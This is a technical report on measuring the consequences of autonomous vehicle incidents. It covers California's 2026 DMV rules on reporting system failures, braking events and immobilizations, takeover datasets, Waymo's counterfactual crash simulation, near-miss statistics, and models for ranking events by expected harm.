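The last annual report covered December 1, 2024 to November 30, 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) reported that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in that time. It warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and all driving under deployment permits, which companies need to run a commercial service.

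Those omissions had become large. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless. A driverless car has no test driver to take over when something feels wrong, so its disengagements are a different kind of event from those in cars with a test driver.

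### The rules of April 2026

California dropped disengagement reports on April 28, 2026, when it adopted the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its statement of reasons, the DMV wrote that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had collectively opposed expanding them, arguing that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The agency agreed and replaced the disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilizations and hard braking. Companies must also report their mileage, so anyone with the data can calculate rates. The definitions below come from the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which requires companies to file the new reports monthly, starting 120 days after the rules take effect.

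A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, even if it only degrades performance. During tests with a driver on board, the company must report every such failure that led the driver to take over, "irrespective of the results of simulations". It can't leave out a failure because a simulation predicted no harm. This should keep some harmless failures in the record, which a consequence ranker needs as well as harmful ones.

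A *braking event* is reportable if the automated system, on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or higher, brakes so that

- the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), and
- the deceleration exceeds 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds.

The company must report when and where the car braked, how hard, how much speed it lost, and what kind of object the system perceived. "No recognized object" is one of the options. The report must also give the distance to the object and the closing speed at the moment braking was triggered.

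Hard braking can indicate either a good response or a false alarm, and these false alarms can cause crashes. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation of Cruise that followed complaints of inappropriate hard braking and ended after a software recall.

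An *immobilization* is a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless car that can't continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The DMV had previously learned of such stops only through social media and the news. Each immobilization report must now contain:

- the date and time
- the location, as coordinates with four decimal places
- the vehicle identification number
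- the speed limit of the road
- how many minutes the car was stopped before a person drove it
- what the automated system, remote staff or others tried before that
- how the car finally left the lane, for example under a remote driver or behind a tow truck
- whether it blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station
- whether it interfered with the scene of an active emergency
- whether it stopped on rail tracks
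- whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once, blocking a lane within 50 meters of each other

Several of these items directly measure the consequences of an event. Two cars may stall for the same reason, but a stall on rail tracks is much more serious, and the old reports had no separate entry for it.

### What the new measures still miss

The new measures depend less on a test driver's temperament. A deceleration of 5 meters per second squared is the same at every company, whereas whether safe operation required a disengagement was a matter of judgment. But the new measures may leave some dangerous events unrecorded.

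| Event | Old rule | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor fails and the test driver takes over | Reportable | Reportable as a system failure |
| The software misjudges a gap and the test driver takes over to avoid a crash | Reportable | Reportable only if the misjudgment counts as a malfunction |
| The test driver takes over to make the ride smoother | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A test car brakes hard by itself on a 40 mph road and drives on | Not reportable | Reportable as a braking event |
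| A test car brakes hard by itself on a 25 mph street and drives on | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The second row is the most worrying. Under the old rule, companies had to report any takeover needed for safety. The new rule applies only when there is a malfunction, but software can work as designed and still rank a hazard too low. The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the water. If a test driver had been aboard and stopped the car in time, the company could have argued that nothing malfunctioned, and a valuable example of a misranked hazard would have gone unreported. The DMV could read the words "degraded or inhibited" in the definition more strictly, so the rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement.

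Braking reports cover only hazards that the car responded to by braking hard. A car generates no braking report if it fails to notice a hazard, steers around it, or slows gently because it expects children near a school, which is probably the best response. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many of the streets where children cross. The Waymo in Santa Monica slowed by about 11 mph before it hit the girl, well above the required drop in speed. If it had stopped just short of her on a street with a limit below 35 mph, there would have been neither a collision nor a braking event to report.

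Braking reports also cover only driving under testing permits, so they omit commercial robotaxi service, where much of the driving now takes place. They explain little about each event. An earlier draft of the rules would have required companies to describe everything that contributed to an event and what they did about it, but the California DMV removed this requirement because collecting the descriptions takes a lot of labor. The agency can still request details about particular incidents. Without those details, a report of hard braking for "another vehicle" doesn't show whether the car avoided a crash or overreacted.

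Immobilization reports may also omit cars that wait a long time and then drive on by themselves, as many Waymos did after the San Francisco power cut. Such cars may fall outside the definition even if they held up traffic.

### Takeovers in cars with driver assistance

Researchers have more detailed public records for cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which controls speed and steering while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the assistance switched off to 10 seconds after, and combines video of the road with the driver's inputs and the motion of the vehicle ahead. About two thirds of the clips come from carmakers' own systems, and the rest from an add-on system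 called openpilot.

Most of the takeovers had nothing to do with danger. Wang and Zhou labeled 4,192 as turns, 3,090 as stops for traffic lights, stop signs and the like, and 2,581 as lane changes. These planned maneuvers make up 60% of the clips. A model trained on the raw clips, with every takeover labeled as dangerous, would largely learn to recognize intersections. Wang and Zhou removed these maneuvers and some unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car.

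People don't always agree on what kind of takeover they are seeing, even with 20 seconds of video. When members of the research team relabeled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, their labels matched the earlier ones 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a separate review, Wang and Zhou looked for takeovers that were *safety-critical*. They screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 meters per second for signs such as very hard braking, a near departure from the lane or a dangerously short gap, and then examined 749 cases by hand. A case could have several labels:

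| Situation | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp curve | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Another vehicle cutting in suddenly | 82 | 10.9% |

These situations are all ordinary, like the school queue in Santa Monica. In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's logged data. The car may have failed to register a familiar object, although it's unclear from the logs which component was at fault.

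The 749 cases are not a count of prevented crashes, because several of the screening thresholds selected the most extreme 2% of takeovers and would have picked out some cases however safe the driving was. Most of the signs were also measured in the seconds after the takeover, so they partly reflect what the driver did. A nervous driver who brakes hard for no good reason can make a harmless event look critical.

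### Time to collision after a takeover

The usual way to express how close two vehicles are to a crash is *time to collision* (TTC), the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed:

TTC = s / c, for c > 0,

where s is the gap and c is how much faster the following car is going. With a gap of 30 meters and a closing speed of 10 meters per second, TTC is 3 seconds. The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, and it gives no value when the gap is steady or growing. California's new braking reports contain both quantities, so the DMV can calculate TTC at the moment a test car reacted.

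In ADAS-TO, TTC often kept falling after a human took over. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest TTC in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. In takeovers that involved braking, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. The 78.5% figure is high partly because it covers only cars that were still closing. Among all 3,827 takeovers with usable measurements before and after the switch-off, the share was 62.5%.

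A falling TTC doesn't mean that the driver made things worse. If b is how much harder the following car is braking than the one ahead, TTC changes at the rate

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s·b / c².

TTC begins to rise only when b exceeds c²/s, which is 3.3 meters per second squared in the example above. But if the vehicle ahead holds its speed, steady braking at half that rate, c²/(2s), is just enough to avoid a collision. With steady braking at 2.5 meters per second squared, TTC would fall from 3.0 to 2.8 seconds before rising, and the gap would stop shrinking at 10 meters. If a ranker measured danger by the lowest TTC after a takeover, its scores would therefore reflect both the hazard and the driver's response.

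Wang and Zhou also examined what prompts drivers to step in. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers and compared it with what the assisted car had been doing beforehand. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than it would have been under the human braking model. This suggests that many drivers take over when the car brakes later than they would, although a car that brakes later can still stop in time. Adding this mismatch to a model that already included the closing speed and the urgency of the approach improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765.

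These results can't provide a failure rate for driverless cars, because those cars have different sensors and software and must handle the turns and traffic lights that accounted for many of the takeovers. Wang and Zhou also acknowledge that the clips don't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

### Safety drivers in remotely driven cars

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) comes closer to isolating takeovers that followed a mistake. It analyzes drives in which 25 trainee remote drivers in a control center drove cars through Las Vegas by video link, covering about 14,292 km. The trainees announced what they intended to do, and a safety driver in the car took over if they departed from the plan, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation.

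Hans and Adamy left out interventions that resulted from technical failures or other people's mistakes, and used video to classify the 183 that remained. Most of the counts here follow from the percentages they report:

| Remote driver's mistake | Interventions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not react in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 37.7% |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 | 22.4% |
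| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19.1% |
| Did not stop in time as a light turned red | 14 | 7.7% |
| Other | 24 | 13.1% |

Interventions by safety drivers fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km and then leveled off. For the largest category, the rate works out to one intervention every 84 km among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience, and about one every 930 km among those with 500 to 800 km. Hans and Adamy attribute the decline to learning, which probably explains most of it. Safety drivers may also have grown more patient with remote drivers they had come to trust, which would reduce the count without any improvement in the driving.

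About 61% of the late reactions to other road users and obstacles happened below 6 mph, often at intersections. Errors may be easy to make in these situations, but a collision at such low speed would usually do less damage than one at 35 mph. The categories describe the type of mistake and don't account for how much damage it could do.

The evidence on these takeovers is unusually clear, because each involved a known error by the remote driver that can be checked on video. Yet Hans and Adamy write that they can't determine whether the interventions were necessary, because the safety driver stepped in before anyone could see whether the error would have led to harm.

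## Estimating what would have happened without the intervention

When a human takes over and prevents a crash, the record doesn't show that the system would have crashed. Each event has two possible outcomes, the harm H₀ if the system carries on and the harm H₁ if a human takes over. Consequence is the expected value of H₀, but the record of a takeover contains only H₁.

Safety drivers tend to take over when the danger looks greatest, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample. Suppose a car often fails to slow for cyclists, and its safety driver always brakes in time. A model trained on the recorded outcomes would learn that driving toward cyclists is harmless. Labeling every takeover as harmful is no better, because many takeovers are casual.

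*Counterfactual simulation* is a way to estimate H₀. Engineers simulate what would have happened if the human had not intervened, and use the simulated outcome in place of the missing one.

### Waymo's method

Waymo's unusually detailed account of such simulations, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), describes four steps.

1. **Rerun the software.** The simulation starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The driving software receives the recorded sensor data and drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
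2. **Check for overlap.** Engineers compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the car never occupies the same place as another road user at the same time, they count no contact.
3. **Model other people's reactions.** An overlap might not mean a collision, because the other person was reacting to what the real car did. Waymo therefore replaces that person's recorded path with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions.
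4. **Grade the severity.** If contact remains, Waymo estimates how likely it is to injure someone, using the speed and angle of impact and what the car hit.

They explain the third step with a hypothetical case. A Waymo with another car behind it detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation, the Waymo keeps slowing. The car behind never slowed in real life, so its recorded path runs through the simulated Waymo. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model adds that braking after a realistic delay.

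Waymo's reaction models are based on the idea that people respond when events differ from what they expected. The company calibrated the models on records of real collisions and near-collisions, and has separate ones for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

Because Waymo uses these models only where it has found an overlap, they can only remove contacts, not add them. If the recorded paths miss each other, Waymo simulates nothing further, even if another driver might have panicked and swerved into the car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events without simulated contact might have ended in a collision.

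They reran the version of the driving software that was in the car at the time, because engineers had since used these same events to improve the software. Testing the newer version on those events would have made it look better than it was.

### What the simulations showed

The results cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They are now of mainly historical interest as a measure of Waymo's safety, but they show what simulation can add to a record. Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

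| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag deployed in some vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |

(Two of the 29 were real contacts that happened after a takeover. Waymo counted them as simulated because the simulated outcome was worse.)

Of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injury, 13 were simulated. A ranker trained only on actual contacts would have missed most of the serious events, because safety drivers had prevented them or made them milder.

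Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to simulated contact. Since there were 29 such contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. This is far more than Waymo reported to California, which defines disengagements more narrowly. A rule that treated every disengagement in Phoenix as a prevented collision would have had a precision below 0.1%.

Most of the simulated collisions arose from familiar situations. Fourteen of the 29 were angled collisions, the kind that happen at intersections and driveways, and in ten of those another driver had failed to yield.

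The last row of the table shows no events in 6.1 million miles, but the true rate of more severe collisions could still have been as high as about one per two million miles, at 95% confidence. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage was too small to draw meaningful conclusions about severe collisions.

### How much to trust a simulated outcome

Waymo simulated only a few seconds after each takeover. This makes the predictions more reliable, since other people's behavior is harder to predict further ahead. But it omits harm that develops slowly, such as a car stalling where it blocks an ambulance, and second impacts, such as when a collision pushes a car into oncoming traffic. In police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, a later impact was worse than the first in about 1% of all cases and 5% of fatal ones.

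A more serious weakness is that Waymo's reaction models gave a single response to each situation. Suppose a car is following 18 meters behind the simulated car, both going 15 meters per second (about 34 mph), when the simulated car brakes to a stop. If the driver behind starts braking equally hard t seconds later, the gap shrinks by 15t meters, so the cars collide only if t is more than 1.2 seconds. A model with a fixed reaction time of 1 second predicts no collision, and the event is labeled "harmless". But if one driver in five takes longer than 1.2 seconds to react, the probability of a collision is 20%.

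Simulated collision rates can depend heavily on the assumed reaction time. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) reports simulations in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes with another car behind it. In scenes preselected for the test, the collision rate reached 86% with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. It was 10% in a run with a reaction time of 1 second and somewhat different braking assumptions.

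People also differ in how they react, not just how fast. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and some freeze, and argues that crash prediction has to cover this range of reactions instead of assuming an average driver.

Schwall and colleagues suggested assigning probabilities to different outcomes as a possible improvement. Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since built a model that could help. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who keeps predicting many possible paths for the other vehicle, at first favoring those that obey traffic norms. Surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expected and wanted. When it reaches a threshold, the driver drops the current plan and searches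 for a new one, which may involve braking, swerving or both.

The researchers tuned the model by hand to match human behavior in two situations, a vehicle ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. Without further tuning, it also reproduced human responses to a third, a vehicle failing to yield at an intersection. Running such a model many times on one takeover would give a probability of contact instead of a yes or no. But the model assumes that the other vehicle doesn't respond to the driver, which is often false in ordinary traffic.

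Waymo also controlled every part of the estimate, including the driving software, the simulator, the reaction models and the severity estimates. The reaction models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. In a companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) says it checks its simulator against real cars on a closed course, for example by comparing simulated with actual hard braking. These checks support the simulated motion of the car, but not the simulated reactions of other people.

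Some of the judgments went against the company's interest. Late one night, a car drove the wrong way in a Waymo's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That result depends on the assumption that the other driver, whom the analysts took to be impaired or fatigued, would have done nothing to avoid the crash. Schwall and colleagues published diagrams and descriptions of all eight of the most severe events, so readers can at least judge whether such assumptions are plausible. The number of contacts there would be if everyone reacted half a second later would be more informative.

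### How realistic simulated traffic is

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that traffic simulators can produce crashes that wouldn't have happened and miss ones that would have.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a common public benchmark for realism. A simulator generates 32 possible futures for a recorded scene, and the benchmark gives them a score from 0 to 1 for how well they match what happened, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The score combines measures such as speed, collisions and distance to the nearest object.

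A simulator can score well on this test and still simulate counterfactuals poorly. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) point out that simulators taking the test usually control every vehicle, including the self-driving car. In a counterfactual simulation, the car's own software controls it, and the simulated traffic has to respond to it. The researchers made the car follow its recorded path while the simulator controlled everyone else. In one scene, the car stopped for a yellow light, and the simulated vehicle behind it didn't react and hit it.

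They called a simulator "confused" by a scene if losing control of the car lowered its realism score by more than 0.05:

| Simulator | Realism score | Scenes that confused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often. An engineer who chose GUMP for its realism score would get more false collisions, and a ranker trained on the results would learn to rate stopping at a yellow light as dangerous.

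The problem seems fixable. Schofield and colleagues believe SMART coped so well because its developers had trained it on recorded traffic, not on scenes it controlled entirely. When Schofield's team retrained TrafficBots with some vehicles following their recorded paths, its confusion rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while its realism score barely changed.

Other simulators produce too few collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulated test in which one vehicle brakes in front of another. The following vehicle used the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping one's distance. With the default settings there were no collisions, because the model keeps very large gaps. The researchers had to vary the simulated drivers from timid to aggressive to get a realistic range of gaps. A developer who used the default model to label takeovers would conclude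 that none of them had prevented a rear-end collision.

Simulators that learn from recorded driving can acquire a similar bias. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests two leading *world models*, Vista and GEM, which generate video of how a scene will continue. Given dashcam footage from shortly before real accidents, the models often generated a future without a collision. Their training data consisted almost entirely of safe driving, partly because the drivers and safety operators who recorded it had resolved most conflicts before they got worse. So the interventions that hide outcomes from a ranker had also biased the tool for estimating those outcomes.

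To fix this, the researchers trained a new model on 6,194 clips of real crashes along with routine driving. It predicted imminent collisions more faithfully and kept the rate of false collisions fairly low. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) takes a related approach, using a simulator that reproduces the reaction times and braking found in real crashes. Before using any simulator to label takeovers, developers could test it on events with known outcomes, both crashes and safe passages.

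### Tracing a takeover to its cause

Another way to sort takeovers is to look for a cause. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to find the moment when another road user did something the driving software had not learned to handle. If they find none, they classify the takeover as casual and leave it out of training.

The method works backward from the takeover. A prediction model, trained on the software's past experience, generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01% under that prediction, the behavior counts as out-of-distribution. The first such moment for each road user marks the start of the cause. In one example, a pedestrian was expected to yield based on the software's past experience, but sped up.

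Zhou and colleagues then retrain the software in a simulation built around that moment. In some runs the road user repeats the unexpected behavior, and in others a reactive model takes over, so that the software doesn't just memorize one scene.

They started from 2,843 disengagements of test cars in Beijing and Guangzhou, but used this collection mainly to identify types of situation. The driving tests used 100 reconstructed cases of each of two types: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and an overtaking car cutting in sharply. They retrained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all of them:

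| Training method | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaying the recorded events | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

DRARL did much better than the alternatives. Starting from the takeover itself gave almost no improvement, which suggests that finding the right moment matters. But the retrained software still got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-ins. These results are all from simulation, so they don't show how the software would do on a real street.

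To test whether the method could also recognize casual takeovers, Zhou and colleagues sampled 2,400 single frames from normal driving and treated each one as a casual disengagement. The method classified 92.5% of them correctly, and 99.7% once the researchers assumed that only road users within 20 meters could be the cause. Real casual takeovers may be harder to recognize, because something often makes the driver uneasy, such as a truck drifting harmlessly within its lane.

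Using single frames also makes the task easier. A real recording contains many frames, and an unusual position in any one of them is enough for the method to assign the takeover a cause. With a 7.5% error rate per frame and 20 independent frames, the method would wrongly find a cause in 79% of casual takeovers. With the 20-meter rule, this falls to about 6%. Successive frames resemble each other, so the true figures would probably be lower, but the test did not measure them.

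A deeper limitation is that DRARL looks for novelty, so if the car mishandles a road user who is behaving normally, it finds no cause and discards the takeover as casual. It also doesn't estimate whether harm would have followed without the takeover. It could help a developer explain a takeover that a simulation has already identified as dangerous, but it's a poor substitute for that simulation.

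### Near misses as substitute labels

Developers can also use *near misses*, events that came close to a collision, as substitute labels, so they don't have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and developers can detect them automatically using measures such as time to collision or hard braking.

No natural time-to-collision (TTC) threshold separates safety-critical conflicts from other conflicts. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold, while *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) reserves "near-crash" for 0.5 seconds or less on a related measure. Wang and Zhou point out that a low TTC doesn't show that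 a collision was unavoidable. TTC also doesn't reflect severity, since a value of 1 second can precede a bump at 5 mph or a fatal crash at 50 mph.

A developer also can't tell from a threshold how many near misses to expect for each crash. One way to estimate this is *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics about rare extremes, much as hydrologists use ordinary floods to estimate the chance of one larger than any on record. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes using the theory to estimate crash risk on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from self-driving cars' sensor data.

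The usual method begins by reversing the sign of TTC, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero. The analyst picks a threshold u, say −1.5 seconds, and keeps only the conflicts beyond it. If u is extreme enough, the amount y by which conflicts exceed it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. The probability that a conflict beyond the threshold reaches zero, and so becomes a crash, is

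R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

With u = −1.5, σ = 0.5 and ξ = −0.2, R is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Multiplying R by the number of such conflicts in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

This extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. If ξ is −0.3 instead of −0.2, R falls from 1% to 0.05%. If it is −0.4, the tail ends before it reaches zero, so the model gives a crash zero probability. An analyst with data on only a few conflicts may not be able to tell these values apart.

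The method also assumes the conflicts are independent and come from the same distribution. This is often untrue of traffic, since one sudden stop can cause several conflicts and wet roads differ from dry ones. It further assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a driver who brakes slightly too late, but a sleeping driver may never brake, and near misses among alert drivers contain little information about that kind of crash.

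Liu and colleagues used two traffic simulators to test the approach at five intersections in Leeds, England. One had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real driving, and the other followed fixed rules. The annual crash rates they predicted from the learned simulator's near misses fell within the 95% confidence interval for the real rate at all five intersections. When they pooled the data from repeated runs, the predictions fell within the interval at three. The rule-based simulator gave only zeros or invalid results.

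This is modest support, because there were so few real crashes that the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals. Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies R by the number of observation periods in a year instead of the number of conflicts, which probably makes the predictions too low. They also scaled up from the morning rush hour to every hour of the year, which probably makes the predictions too high.

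The clearest result is that, at the intersection with the most real crashes, the learned simulator's crashes implied a rate of 47,304 a year, when the real rate was 2.67. At three other intersections, it produced no crashes. Its near misses were fairly realistic because its training data included many of them, but the data included hardly any crashes. A developer using such a simulator to label takeovers would do better to record how close the vehicles came than whether they collided.

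Nuclear regulators have graded near misses by probability for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts take everything that was wrong at a plant during an event, including equipment that was out for maintenance, and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. For faults that didn't trigger a shutdown or similar event, they calculate how much the fault raised that probability. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2024, a transformer fire shut down a reactor at the Waterford plant, but it didn't count as a precursor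 because the probability of core damage was six in a million, below the higher threshold that applied to such shutdowns there. The NRC identified ten precursors that year, after screening out 141 of 165 event reports at the first stage, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a count of precursors would not have shown.

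## Training a model to rank events by consequence

To train a consequence ranker, developers first need an exact target. If x is what the system's sensors report, π is how the system would act if it carried on, and s_k is the severity of outcome k, the number to learn is

C(x) = Σ_k P(k | x, π) · s_k.

Here are three invented events, with severities on a scale where a scratched bumper counts as 1:

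| Event | Novelty rank | Probability of harm | Severity | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trailer in the next lane carries a giant fiberglass lobster | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A strip of truck tire lies in the car's lane | 2 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 |
| A parked van hides one end of a crosswalk, and the car plans to pass at 30 mph | 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

Ranking the events by consequence gives the exact reverse of ranking them by novelty. Ranking them by probability alone would put the tire first, because that leaves out how much worse it is to hit a person.

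The probability and severity also depend on what the car is about to do. If it already plans to pass the van at 15 mph, the probability might fall to 1 in 10,000 and the severity to 2,000. The consequence would then be 0.2, and the tire would rank first. A ranker that scores only the scene can't account for the car's plan.

Developers could train one model directly on H₀, the harm that would have followed had the system carried on. But a few very severe events would dominate the training. It is probably easier to learn two quantities and multiply them:

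C(x) = P(H₀ > 0 | x) · E[H₀ | H₀ > 0, x].

Minor crashes can help with the first factor. Developers can use crash records from ordinary cars for the second, since injuries depend largely on the crash's speed and angle and on who was hit.

The main approaches in the literature each learn only part of this target:

| Approach | Labels | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure prediction | Successful runs, often failed ones too | Chance that the system fails at its task |
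| Regret | What everyone in the scene went on to do | How much better another action would have been |
| Novelty and risk gates | Human demonstrations and whether runs reached the goal | Unfamiliarity, and chance of not reaching the goal |
| Analyst feedback | An expert's yes or no on the strangest events | Resemblance to events the expert cared about |
| Language models | Few or none for the task itself | Whether a description of the scene sounds dangerous |

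### Predicting the system's own failures

The most direct approach is to record many runs, label each as a success or a failure, and train a second model to tell the two apart. *SAFE* (2025) does this for *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. These models often, but not always, fail at unfamiliar tasks, so a detector that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would be of little use.

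The input to the detector is the robot model's own internal features e_t at each time step t. A small network g turns them into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes it between 0 and 1, and the score adds up these numbers over the run so far:

s_t = Σ_{τ ≤ t} σ(g(e_τ)).

With y = 1 for a failed run and y = 0 for a successful one, training minimizes

Σ_runs [ y · Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) · Σ_t s_t ].

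Training pushes every step's contribution toward 1 in failed runs and toward 0 in successful ones. Labeling takes little work because nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong, but the good early steps of a failed run also count as failures.

The researchers tested the detector on tasks it had trained on and on tasks they had held back. These are average AUROCs in simulation:

| Score | Training tasks | Held-back tasks |
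| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, small feedforward network | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The researchers also gave the other three scores failed runs, so here these scores measure more than novelty. Each compares an input's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures. SAFE's advantage appears only on the tasks held back from training, which is where a ranker for novel events needs it.

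A self-driving car rarely fails, so its developers may have few failures to learn from. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best score, logpZO, uses a model that transforms ordinary observations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. An observation that lands far from the center of the curve counts as suspicious. The best score in each setting reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a score in advance.

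A failure detector that learns only from successes is again detecting novelty, and it raises the usual false alarms. Xu and colleagues had one robot fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. Another robot, trained on white and gray towels, wiped up a spill with a green one. With thresholds set in ordinary conditions, most failure scores did worse in these new conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. They point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a flag. Setting the thresholds with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such runs when it meets something for the first time.

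Both methods predict whether the robot will fail at its task, but some failures do more harm than others. Dropping a towel and dropping a kitchen knife near someone's foot are both failures. A developer could use either method to estimate the first factor of the target, but would still need a model of severity.

### Measuring how much an error changes the plan

A self-driving car predicts what other road users will do, and many of its wrong predictions don't matter. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) gives the example of a car that wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, which causes no harm. But if the car wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will drive off, it may crash.

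To tell such cases apart, they use *regret*, the difference between the best the car could have done in hindsight and what it did. If R is the reward that the planning software tries to maximize, â is the action it took and h is what the other road users really did,

regret = max_a R(a, h) − R(â, h).

The inputs are logs of complete encounters, and the labels come from the same logs because h is known afterward. People don't have to judge which events were dangerous, but they still have to design a reward with a sensible penalty for collisions.

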